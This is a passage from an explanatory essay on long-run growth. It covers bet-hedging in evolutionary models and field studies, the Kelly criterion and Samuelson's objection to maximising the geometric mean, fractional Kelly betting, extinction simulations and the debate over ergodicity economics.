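| −6 (25%) or 1.5 (75%) | −0.375 | 0.61 | 37% | 58% |
| −0.375 always | −0.375 | 0.41 | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 300 million |
| 6 (25%) or −1.5 (75%) | +0.375 | 0.39 | 1 in 20 billion | 25% |
| 0.375 always | +0.375 | 0.59 | 31% | 31% |

With fast switching, the mutant with left-skewed payoffs does well even though its mean payoff is lower than the residents'. The mutant with the mirror-image, right-skewed payoffs has almost no chance of succeeding, even though its mean is higher than the residents'. *Navigating Uncertainty* finds the same pattern more generally. Under fast switching, it can be worth accepting a lower mean to get more variance when payoffs are left-skewed, or less variance when they are right-skewed.

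For growth factors, skewness has the opposite effect, because the logarithm puts no limit on the harm from a rare large loss, whereas the S-curve does. A payoff of −6 gives the mutant a replacement probability of 0.002, and a payoff of −3 would give it only 0.047, so the rare bad state is hardly worse at −6 than at −3. The common payoff of 1.5 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.82. If the signs of the payoffs are reversed, the S-curve limits the benefit of the rare large gain instead, and most of the harm comes from the frequent losses of 1.5.

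The geometric-mean argument still works if we apply it to growth instead of payoffs. In a large population, the ratio of mutants to residents multiplies each generation by e^(2g − 1). For the left-skewed mutant, this factor is 0.37 in the bad state and 1.89 in the good one. A generation spent entirely in the bad state reduces the ratio by at most about 63%, however low the mutants' payoff. Weighted by the time spent in each state, the geometric mean of the factors is 1.26, so the mutants' share grows. For the right-skewed mirror image, it is 0.80. Left-skewed payoffs help because of how the model turns payoffs into growth.

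Slow switching gives gamblers a further advantage. If the environment stays in one state long enough, a mutant that does better than the residents only in that state can still take over. The right-skewed mutant in the table has a 25% chance, because a quarter of the time it starts in its good state and almost certainly wins. Its chance would still be 25% if its common payoff were −3 instead of −1.5, lowering its mean payoff from 0.375 to −0.75. But a mutant whose payoff is always 0.375 has a better chance, at 31%. This fits a general pattern. *Navigating Uncertainty* finds that with slow switching, gambling tends to help mutants with a lower mean payoff than the residents, while those with a higher mean usually do better by reducing variance.

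The paper checks these results with simulations of 50 or 100 individuals, averaging over 100,000 runs per case. One mutant is equally likely to get a payoff of −7 or 5, for a mean of −1. If the environment switches after every step, the formula predicts that the mutant has a 0.5% chance of taking over a population of 100, half the chance of a neutral mutant. If the environment switches only once every ten generations on average, the simulated mutant is much more likely to take over. Its numbers rise and collapse repeatedly, and a long enough run of good payoffs lets it replace every resident.

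This advantage exists only because the population is finite, so mutants can take over during a good spell and leave no residents to recover. In an infinite population, the equation in *Navigating Uncertainty* implies that the logarithm of the ratio of mutants to residents changes by 2ḡ − 1 per generation on average, however slowly the environment switches. Unless ḡ is exactly 0.5, one type's share eventually approaches 100%. *Navigating Uncertainty* instead describes a range of payoffs for which an infinite population would alternate between mostly mutants and mostly residents. The probability distribution behind that range also has an infinite total, so it can't describe a stable pattern of alternation.

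The paper also repeats the analysis with g as the measure of fitness. With fast switching, only mean fitness affects the mutant's chances. With slow switching, reducing the variance of fitness can help a mutant with a mean above 0.5, even if its mean falls slightly. This is bet-hedging in the strict sense, although the advantage in the paper's example is small. Raising the variance can help a mutant with a mean below 0.5.

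### Repeated decisions in one lifetime

Behavioural ecologists have long used an S-shaped curve to explain why animals sometimes choose a variable food source over a steady one. A hungry animal needs a certain amount of food to survive the night. Below that threshold, a gain raises its chance of survival more than an equal loss lowers it, so the variable source can give a better chance on average. This reasoning, called the energy budget rule, concerns average fitness within one lifetime, whereas bet-hedging concerns growth over many generations and can favour the steady source.

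Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated the two effects together. In their simpler model, a safe option always pays 1.8 and a variable option pays 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, averaging 2. Each individual makes n decisions in its lifetime, and its number of offspring depends on the sum of the payoffs. The table shows the geometric mean payoff per decision from always choosing the variable option, when all individuals face the same conditions at the same time.

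| Decisions per lifetime | Variable option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.8 |

Payoffs add up within a lifetime and multiply only between generations. With more decisions per lifetime, good and bad luck mostly cancel before reproduction, so the variable option's higher average matters more than its variance.

Luck that differs between individuals has a similar effect. Haaland and colleagues use a number g, the grain, to set how far individuals share the same conditions. Each individual's conditions match the overall state with probability 0.5 + g/2, so the correlation between two individuals' conditions is g². With one decision per lifetime, the geometric mean of the variable option is 2√(1 − 0.81g²), which is higher than 1.8 when g is below 0.48.

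Simulations by Haaland and colleagues gave the same result. Each followed a population of 5,000 for 2,000 seasons, with 100 repetitions for each combination of settings. A gene set each individual's probability of choosing the variable option. When g was 0 or 0.25, populations evolved to choose that option, however many decisions each individual made. With g = 0 and one decision per lifetime, half of the individuals that chose it hardly reproduced, but the tendency to choose it still spread. When g was high, populations with few decisions per lifetime evolved to choose the safe option, while those with ten chose the variable one almost every time.

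Even with one decision and fully shared conditions, members of the fastest-growing genotype occasionally choose the variable option. If they do so with probability p, the genotype's average payoff is 1.8 + 2p in a good season and 1.8 − 1.6p in a bad one. When generations don't overlap, growth is highest at p = 0.11, which is the Kelly stake for this gamble with the safe option in place of cash.

In a second model, Haaland and colleagues added the S-shaped link between energy and reproduction. Gambling on a small gain or loss of energy raised hungry individuals' expected fitness by about 5–10%. Selection favoured caution only when individuals made one or perhaps two decisions in a lifetime and largely shared both their energy levels and their luck.

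Haaland and colleagues conclude that bet-hedging is unlikely to affect everyday foraging, because animals search for food so many times before they reproduce. It is more likely to matter for rare decisions, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay, if the same weather affects the whole population. *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* cites similar theoretical work, in which the benefit of bet-hedging fades and specialising on one environment works better if the environment changes too often within an organism's lifetime.

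### How strong is the evidence from nature?

Many organisms appear to hedge their bets, but this is hard to prove. Cautious behaviour alone isn't enough evidence, because playing safe can raise arithmetic mean fitness, whereas bet-hedging lowers it.

A small bird in winter needs enough fat to survive a cold night, but extra weight makes it easier for predators to catch. If too little fat is much more dangerous than too much, and the bird can't control its fat exactly, it should aim for slightly more than the ideal amount. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) call this effect insurance in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*.

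In one model, fitness falls steeply on one side of the best trait value and gently on the other. When individuals' traits vary around their target with a standard deviation of half the curve's width, the best target moves 0.04 widths towards the gentle side. When the standard deviation is twice the width, it moves 0.46 widths. Both shifts occur without any variation between generations. Such variation can make a further shift worthwhile, and only that further shift is bet-hedging.

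Starrfelt and Kokko raise the same problem with a study of frogs. Females that laid eggs in several nests with different males had more surviving offspring on average, and that higher average is enough to explain the behaviour without lower variance.

The biologist Andrew Simons proposed six increasingly convincing kinds of evidence for bet-hedging. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* lists them:

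1. a description of a trait that might be bet-hedging
2. measurements of how much the relevant environment varies
3. a genetic basis for the variation in the trait
4. effects of the variation on fitness
5. experiments showing a higher geometric mean in a fluctuating environment
6. a match between the observed amount of variation and the amount that theory predicts

The fruit flies in the study differ in how strongly they prefer light. Strains from Finland and Kenya differ in how variable this preference is, and the difference persists in the laboratory. Light and temperature also fluctuate more in Finland. These findings provide the first three kinds of evidence. The effects on fitness are still speculative, and the paper calls proving that such variation is bet-hedging "a tall order".

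Some studies find no link between variation in a trait and variation in the environment. Annual killifishes live in pools that dry out, so eggs that develop at different speeds could protect a family against an early or late rainy season. If that were why the speeds vary, they should vary more where the environment is less predictable. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* reports no such relationship.

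The best-known case is desert annual plants, whose seeds don't all germinate in the first suitable year. Dormant seeds may die before they sprout, which lowers average fitness, but they protect the lineage against a year in which every seedling fails. Field observations by Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable fit a mathematical model of this idea. Species whose fitness after germination varies more from year to year keep a larger share of their seeds in the soil, as bet-hedging predicts.

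*Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* suggests that cause and effect could be reversed. Where many seeds stay safely in the soil, mutations that make the growing plants' success more variable may spread. Species with large seed banks would then end up with more variable fitness, even if their dormancy evolved for some other reason. Comparing species can't show which came first. One test would be to grow the same species under more and less variable conditions for many generations and see whether the share of dormant seeds changes.

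## Is long-run growth the right thing to maximise?

Over enough rounds, someone who maximises long-run growth will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a clearly different strategy. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted this but thought it a poor reason for most people to maximise growth. In the rare cases where the growth maximiser ends up behind, the gap can be enormous, and people whose utility isn't logarithmic may care more about those cases than about all the rest. It can also take hundreds or thousands of rounds before the growth maximiser is almost certain to be ahead.

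### The case for growth

Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) compares a gambler who always makes the Kelly bet with one who follows any other strategy, including one that adjusts stakes to past results. With probability one, the ratio of the other gambler's wealth to the Kelly gambler's approaches a finite limit, whose expected value is at most 1. If the other strategy stays clearly different from the Kelly bet, as a fixed stake of another size does, the ratio goes to zero. Algoet and Cover's *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) proved that maximising the expected logarithm is best in the long run however the market behaves.

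The Kelly bettor also reaches distant targets sooner. The number of rounds needed to multiply wealth by a large factor is roughly the logarithm of that factor divided by the growth rate. The card counter with a 51% chance of winning each hand needs about 23,000 hands to turn $1 into $100 when staking the Kelly amount of 2%, and about 30,700 when staking 1%. Breiman proved that the Kelly bettor's expected time is shorter than that of any essentially different strategy once the target is large enough. Another strategy may reach nearer targets faster, but only by a limited number of rounds.

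Breiman guessed that the fastest way to reach a fixed target is to make Kelly bets until wealth reaches some threshold, then bet enough to reach the target in one round. Fifty years later, Hayes (2011) found a counterexample in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*.

A deadline can make the Kelly bet useless for reaching a target. Suppose a gambler has $1, needs $2, and can bet three times at even money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking the Kelly amount, 20% of wealth, each time gives at most $1.73. The best plan is to stake 50 cents on the first toss. After that, the gambler stakes 50 cents if wealth is $1.50 and everything if it is $1 or less. This plan succeeds if at least two of the three tosses land heads, which has probability 64.8%.

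Growth maximisers also do well in some short contests. Bell and Cover (1980) analysed a game in which two investors start with equal capital and each tries to finish with more money than the other. Before investing, each may exchange the starting capital for a fair gamble. If an investor exchanges it for a random amount spread evenly between zero and twice its value, then invests to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth, no opponent can win more than half the time.

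Without the preliminary gamble, someone who makes the Kelly bet on a 40% chance at 2 to 1 ends with 1.2 times their wealth 40% of the time and 0.9 times otherwise, so an opponent who holds cash wins 60% of the time. If the Kelly bettor takes that gamble first, the opponent wins only 50% of the time. Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, extended the result to many other ways of scoring the contest, over one round or several.

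### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson's best-known criticism is *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971. He accepts that over a long sequence the growth maximiser is virtually certain to finish with more wealth, and so more utility. He denies that maximising growth therefore gives the highest expected utility over any finite number of rounds, or even comes close to doing so as the rounds increase. Expected utility depends on how much one investor beats another by, as well as how often.

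The counterexample is power utility, u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where w is wealth and γ measures risk aversion. (Samuelson uses γ for the exponent, which is 1 − γ here.) Log utility is the case γ = 1. Fight Finance's *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages* sets out a choice from Samuelson's paper. For each dollar invested, one investment pays $2.70 or $0.30 with equal chance, another pays $1.44 or $0.81, and cash pays $1. The table gives each option's certainty equivalent, the sure amount an investor would value equally.

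| Risk aversion γ | $2.70 or $0.30 | $1.44 or $0.81 | Cash | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximises expected money) | 1.50 | 1.125 | 1 | $2.70 or $0.30 |
| 0.5 (square-root utility) | 1.20 | 1.103 | 1 | $2.70 or $0.30 |
| 1 (log utility) | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1 | $1.44 or $0.81 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.037 | 1 | $1.44 or $0.81 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.998 | 1 | Cash |

If rounds are independent, the certainty equivalent of T rounds is the one-round certainty equivalent raised to the power T. The investments therefore rank in the same order however many rounds there are, and the gaps between them widen as rounds are added. Over 100 rounds, someone with square-root utility values the riskiest investment at $83 million per dollar invested and the growth maximiser's choice at $17,000.

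Yet the growth maximiser will probably be richer. If the same coin decides both investments, the riskier one is ahead after 100 tosses only if at least 62 land heads, which has a probability of 1%. More than half of the riskier investment's expected square-root utility comes from sequences with at least 75 heads, which occur about once in 3.5 million attempts. Someone who prefers that investment has to care a great deal about such outcomes, and nobody could pay out the largest of them. By contrast, a more cautious investor with γ = 3 turns down typical growth of 8% a round because they give so much weight to the bad sequences.

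Samuelson finds instead that no fixed plan is optimal when utility has a ceiling and is finite at zero wealth. Maximising growth may be the best of the fixed plans, but over a long enough horizon infinitely many similar ones do equally well. The optimal plan changes with wealth, usually taking more risk than the growth-maximising plan when wealth is low and less when it is high.

Samuelson returned to the subject in 1979 with *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*. In the opening, written in words of one syllable, he concedes that the growth maximiser's odds of ending up richer than Samuelson, whose taste for risk is different, "go to one as N soars", where N is the number of plays.

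### Ziemba's reply

In letters to the finance professor William Ziemba, Samuelson describes three investors. Tom has square-root utility, Dick has log utility and Harriet has γ = 2. Each divides their wealth between cash, which earns nothing, and a stock that turns each dollar into $4 or $0.25 with equal probability. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) reports that Harriet would put 2/9 of her wealth into the stock, Dick half of his and Tom all of his. The table gives their certainty equivalents for one round.

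| Share in the stock | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9 | 1.214 | 1.179 | 1.111 |
| 1/2 | 1.406 | 1.250 | 1.000 |
| All | 1.563 | 1.000 | 0.471 |

If Dick persuades Tom or Harriet to hold half their wealth in the stock, as he does, their certainty equivalent falls by 10%. Over ten rounds, it falls by 65%. Yet if they keep to their own plans, Dick will almost certainly end up richer than either of them.

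Ziemba accepts that the Kelly strategy maximises expected utility only for people with log utility, and that no single utility function fits everybody. He also agrees that a Kelly bettor can do badly over any horizon, and illustrates this with a simulation. The bettor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each returning 1.14 on average for every 1 staked. The bets range from a 57% chance at even money to a 19% chance at 5 to 1. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs.

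| Final wealth | Kelly stake | Half the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Highest | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Runs that didn't end above 1,000 | 130 | 46 |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The unluckiest Kelly bettor lost 98% of the starting money despite a 14% advantage on every bet. But the typical Kelly bettor finished with more than twice as much as the typical half-Kelly bettor.

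Ziemba relies on Markowitz to reconcile the two positions. Markowitz points out that, with probability one, the growth maximiser eventually gets ahead of someone who rebalances to a slower-growing portfolio, and stays ahead. He thinks this justifies saying that the faster-growing portfolio does better in the long run, but not that anyone with a finite life should hold it. If investors have a fixed utility function for final wealth, such as Tom's or Harriet's, Samuelson is right at every horizon. If they instead value the growth rate they achieve, maximising the expected logarithm becomes optimal as the horizon lengthens.

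Samuelson considered a similar criterion, maximising the expected average compound return, and called it arbitrary. Mathematics can't settle whether growth is the right thing to maximise, because that depends on what people value. Growth maximisers have an argument that requires no utility function, but it applies to people who want to be ahead most of the time and don't mind how far behind they might fall the rest of the time.

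### How other investors weigh variance and skewness

Power utility also makes it possible to compare log utility with other attitudes to variance and skewness. Expanding the utility function around the mean μ, as for the logarithm, gives a certainty equivalent of about

μ − γσ²/(2μ) + γ(γ + 1)m₃/(6μ²).

This is the cubic approximation to the geometric mean when γ = 1, and both corrections disappear when γ = 0. Aversion to variance rises in proportion to γ, while preference for a higher third central moment rises faster. Going from log utility (γ = 1) to γ = 2 doubles the weight on variance and triples the weight on the third central moment.

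The table applies this to two gambles with a mean of 1. One pays 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The other has a higher variance and pays 2.8 with probability 10% and 0.8 otherwise. The certainty equivalents are exact.

| γ | Weight on variance | Weight on m₃ | Even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 | 2.8 (10%) or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.933 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.866 | 0.907 |
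| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.862 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.593 | 0.821 |

Every risk-averse investor in the table prefers the gamble with more variance, and its advantage grows with risk aversion. According to the approximation, an investor prefers the higher-variance option if its third moment exceeds the other's by more than 3μ/(γ + 1) times the difference in variance. This multiple is 1.5μ for log utility, μ when γ = 2 and 0.5μ when γ = 5.

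As with the logarithm, the approximation fails badly for the near-ruin gamble, which occasionally loses 99%. For an investor with γ = 2, the formula gives a certainty equivalent of about 1.00, but the exact value is 0.25. The rare loss lowers the gamble's value far more for this investor than for a growth maximiser, who values it at 0.884.

Economists disagree about which γ describes real people. Samuelson thought Harriet's γ of 2 fitted much of the evidence from US share returns. But someone with γ = 2 and $1 million would pay half of it to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of being left with $1, while someone with log utility would pay about $14. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* also relies on extreme choices. It limits wealth to realistic levels and finds that any γ outside the range 0.75 to 1.15 implies choices that very few people would make. The argument assumes that one γ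 describes a person at every level of wealth, which need not be true.

The choice of γ can matter less in practice. In *The maximum geometric mean criterion*, Haim Levy finds that, over long but finite horizons, the growth-maximising mixture of shares and bonds is also the best one for every γ below 1.7. This is probably because investors who would ideally put more than 100% of their wealth in shares, but can't borrow, all hold only shares, even if their attitudes to risk are quite different.

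### How long is the long run?

Suppose one option's long-run growth rate is higher than another's by d, and the difference between their log growth factors has a variance of v per round. After n rounds, the expected lead in log wealth is n·d, with a standard deviation of √(n·v). Using the normal approximation, the faster option is ahead with 95% probability after about

n = 2.7 · v/d² rounds.

The 2.8/0.8 gamble and the even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 differ by 0.046 in mean log growth per round. If the draws are independent, the variance of the per-round difference in log growth is 0.443, so it takes about 570 rounds for the gamble with the higher growth rate to have a 95% chance of being ahead. After 100 rounds that chance is only about 75%. Both gambles have widely spread outcomes, but the gap between their growth rates, almost 5% a round, is large.

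The strategy with higher long-run growth takes much longer to pull ahead reliably when the options are similar. A card counter who stakes 2% needs about 108,000 hands to be 95% likely to be ahead of one who stakes 1% on the same hands. For small bets, the number of rounds needed depends on θ, the mean return above cash divided by its standard deviation. US shares had a θ of roughly 0.4 a year in Mindlin's data, if cash earned nothing after inflation.

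| Comparison | Rounds for a 95% chance of being ahead | Years if θ = 0.4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half the Kelly stake against cash | 4.8/θ² | 30 |
| Kelly stake against cash | 10.8/θ² | 68 |
| Kelly stake against half the Kelly stake | 43/θ² | 271 |

Over a working life of 40 years, an investor can therefore be fairly confident of beating cash by staking half the Kelly amount, but can't expect the results to show that the full stake is better. These figures also assume that the investor knows the mean and variance exactly.

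Aucamp (1993), in *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, reaches a similar conclusion from theory and evidence. The growth maximiser can almost dominate within a moderate number of rounds when risk is low, but the long run can be very long for risky ventures and undiversified speculative shares. Diversification helps because it lowers v.

### Giving up growth for safety

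Fractional Kelly betting means staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. For small bets, half the Kelly stake gives three quarters of the maximum growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth from 50% to 12.5%. An investor with γ = 2 would choose almost exactly this stake, since the best stake for small bets is the Kelly stake divided by γ.

Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, derive fractional stakes without starting from a utility function. The law of large numbers gives the growth rate, and the central limit theorem describes how far log wealth deviates from it. These deviations depend on the variance of ln(1 + f·r), where f is the stake and r the return. They subtract λ times this variance from the growth rate and maximise the result. Any positive λ gives a stake below the Kelly stake, and every fractional stake maximises growth under some limit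 on the variance.

In their example, a bettor has a 75% chance of winning at even money. The Kelly stake is 50%, which gives a growth rate of 0.131 and a variance of 0.226. With λ = 1 the best stake is about 20%, which cuts the growth rate by 38% to 0.081 and the variance by 86% to 0.031.

For small bets, this penalty leads to the same stake as power utility with γ = 1 + 2λ. A growth maximiser who subtracts a penalty for variance therefore behaves much like a cautious investor in Samuelson's framework, and must still choose λ. Ziemba describes a related 1993 result by David Luenberger. Among investors who care only about wealth in the limit, some should maximise the expected logarithm, and others should trade it off against the variance of the logarithm.

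*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (Takuya Okabe and Jin Yoshimura, 2022) goes further, measuring growth by the mean of the log growth factor divided by its standard deviation. For a 60% chance of winning at even money, the Kelly stake is 20%, but maximising this ratio means not betting at all, so the bettor's wealth never grows. The ratio is 0.10 at the Kelly stake and rises to nearly 0.20 as the stake shrinks towards zero. It is useful for estimating the chance of being ahead of one's starting wealth after a given number of rounds.

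### Populations that can die out

A similar problem arises in biology. In a model that multiplies a population by a positive factor each year, the population never reaches zero, but real populations consist of whole individuals and can die out during a run of bad years. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals, with each individual's number of offspring varying randomly around that year's growth factor.

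Three of their populations each had two equally likely growth factors: 0.8 and 0.75, 0.6 and 1.0, or 0.5 and 1.2. Each pair has a geometric mean of 0.775, so all three populations were heading for extinction. After about 15 generations, the population with factors of 0.5 and 1.2 was the most likely to be still alive, because its greater variation gave it a better chance of a run of good years. Even with a slightly higher geometric mean, the steadiest population was less likely to survive than the most variable one.

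They also compared a specialist with factors of 0.6 and 1.0 and a bet-hedger with factors of 0.8 and 0.79. The bet-hedger has a higher geometric mean, 0.795 against 0.775. In a million simulated runs, the bet-hedger survived more often for the first 30 generations, but the specialist survived more often after 40.

By then few populations were left. The specialist's expected size after 40 generations is 100 × 0.8⁴⁰, or 0.013 individuals, so at most 1.3% of its populations can have survived. Okabe and colleagues describe the differences as extremely small. The reversal also depends on treating the fitnesses as actual growth factors. In the original rainfall example they are on an arbitrary scale, and doubling them all would make both populations grow quickly.

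In another of their examples, a population divides its offspring between a safe habitat with a growth factor of 0.98 and a risky one with a factor of 1.2 in two years out of three and 0.7 in the other. The geometric mean is highest when about 85% go to the risky habitat. A mixture also did best in the simulations, but the best proportion depended on the number of generations. Okabe and colleagues conclude that the geometric mean is still a useful guide, though not an exact measure of survival.

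The geometric mean alone also can't predict when bet-hedging will evolve in small populations. Okabe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Weissman and colleagues on the chance that one of two competing types takes over a finite population. When the types' geometric means differ by about 0.01, the type more likely to take over can change at a population size of around 100.

### Ergodicity economics and its critics

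Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible outcomes at one moment. Wealth that multiplies at random is not ergodic, but the growth of its logarithm is, as the coin with factors of 1.5 and 0.6 illustrates. Ergodicity economics, a research programme that the physicist Ole Peters started in 2011, bases a theory of decisions on this difference. On this theory, people should, and perhaps do, maximise the growth of their own wealth over time, and economists don't need to assume that people have particular tastes for risk.

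In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters acknowledges that the calculation is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's log utility, but he justifies it by growth over time. Bernoulli also accepted a square-root utility function, which has no such connection with growth, and Peters objects that people can use a concept this flexible to justify recklessness. Tom's willingness to put everything into a stock with no typical growth is an example.

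Peters and Adamou predict that people's attitudes to risk should change with how their wealth evolves, and this has some experimental support. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder and colleagues found that people behaved roughly as if they had log utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and roughly as if they were maximising expected money when gambles added to it.

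Critics dispute what caused the shift. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang argue that the two conditions also differed in how ambiguous the probabilities were and how hard they were to work out. They add that the analysis applied a theory of single choices to a sequence of choices. Goldstein finds that expected utility theory predicts a similar shift when people plan over several periods. The experiment therefore doesn't yet distinguish between the two theories.

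Doctor, Wakker and Wang also object to using long-run growth for short-term decisions. Suppose someone with $10,000 must either lose $9,999 for certain or accept a gamble in which they win $10,000 unless a one-in-a-billion event occurs, in which case they lose everything. The gamble's growth rate is minus infinity, so a growth maximiser takes the certain loss. Log utility leads to the same absurd choice, so calling the criterion a growth rate doesn't remove the problem.

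Users of the forum LessWrong have debated whether the Kelly criterion depends on log utility. The post *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that the criterion is mainly about repeated bets, and quotes Bell and Cover's remark that maximising the expected logarithm "has nothing to do with utility theory". It also lists the claim that no strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time, which is true only with Bell and Cover's preliminary gamble.

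One reply is that repetition alone doesn't produce the logarithm. Someone who wants as much money as possible on average should choose the bet with the highest expected return in every round, however many rounds there are. In a game like the coin toss, this person will almost certainly lose nearly everything, but sees nothing wrong with that because a few enormous wins make up for it in the average. Most arguments from repeated bets therefore assume that people care about typical outcomes. A similar objection to Peters is that measuring success by a growth rate, which compares wealth by ratios, already brings in the logarithm that the theory is meant to justify.

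The reply also questions which sequence of bets a time average should cover. Real lives end, so a theory based on an endless sequence has to use a hypothetical one, whereas expected utility can use the actual number of bets. The reply concedes that natural selection would be unlikely to produce creatures that lose everything with near certainty. Another participant suggests that agents who do well in typical circumstances will therefore look as if they had log utility, whatever they value.

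The reply includes a guess that, under some assumptions, anyone with diminishing returns to money will behave more and more like a log-utility investor as the number of bets increases. Power utility is a counterexample. Harriet's returns to money diminish faster than Dick's, yet she puts 2/9 of her wealth into the stock whether she has one round left or a thousand.
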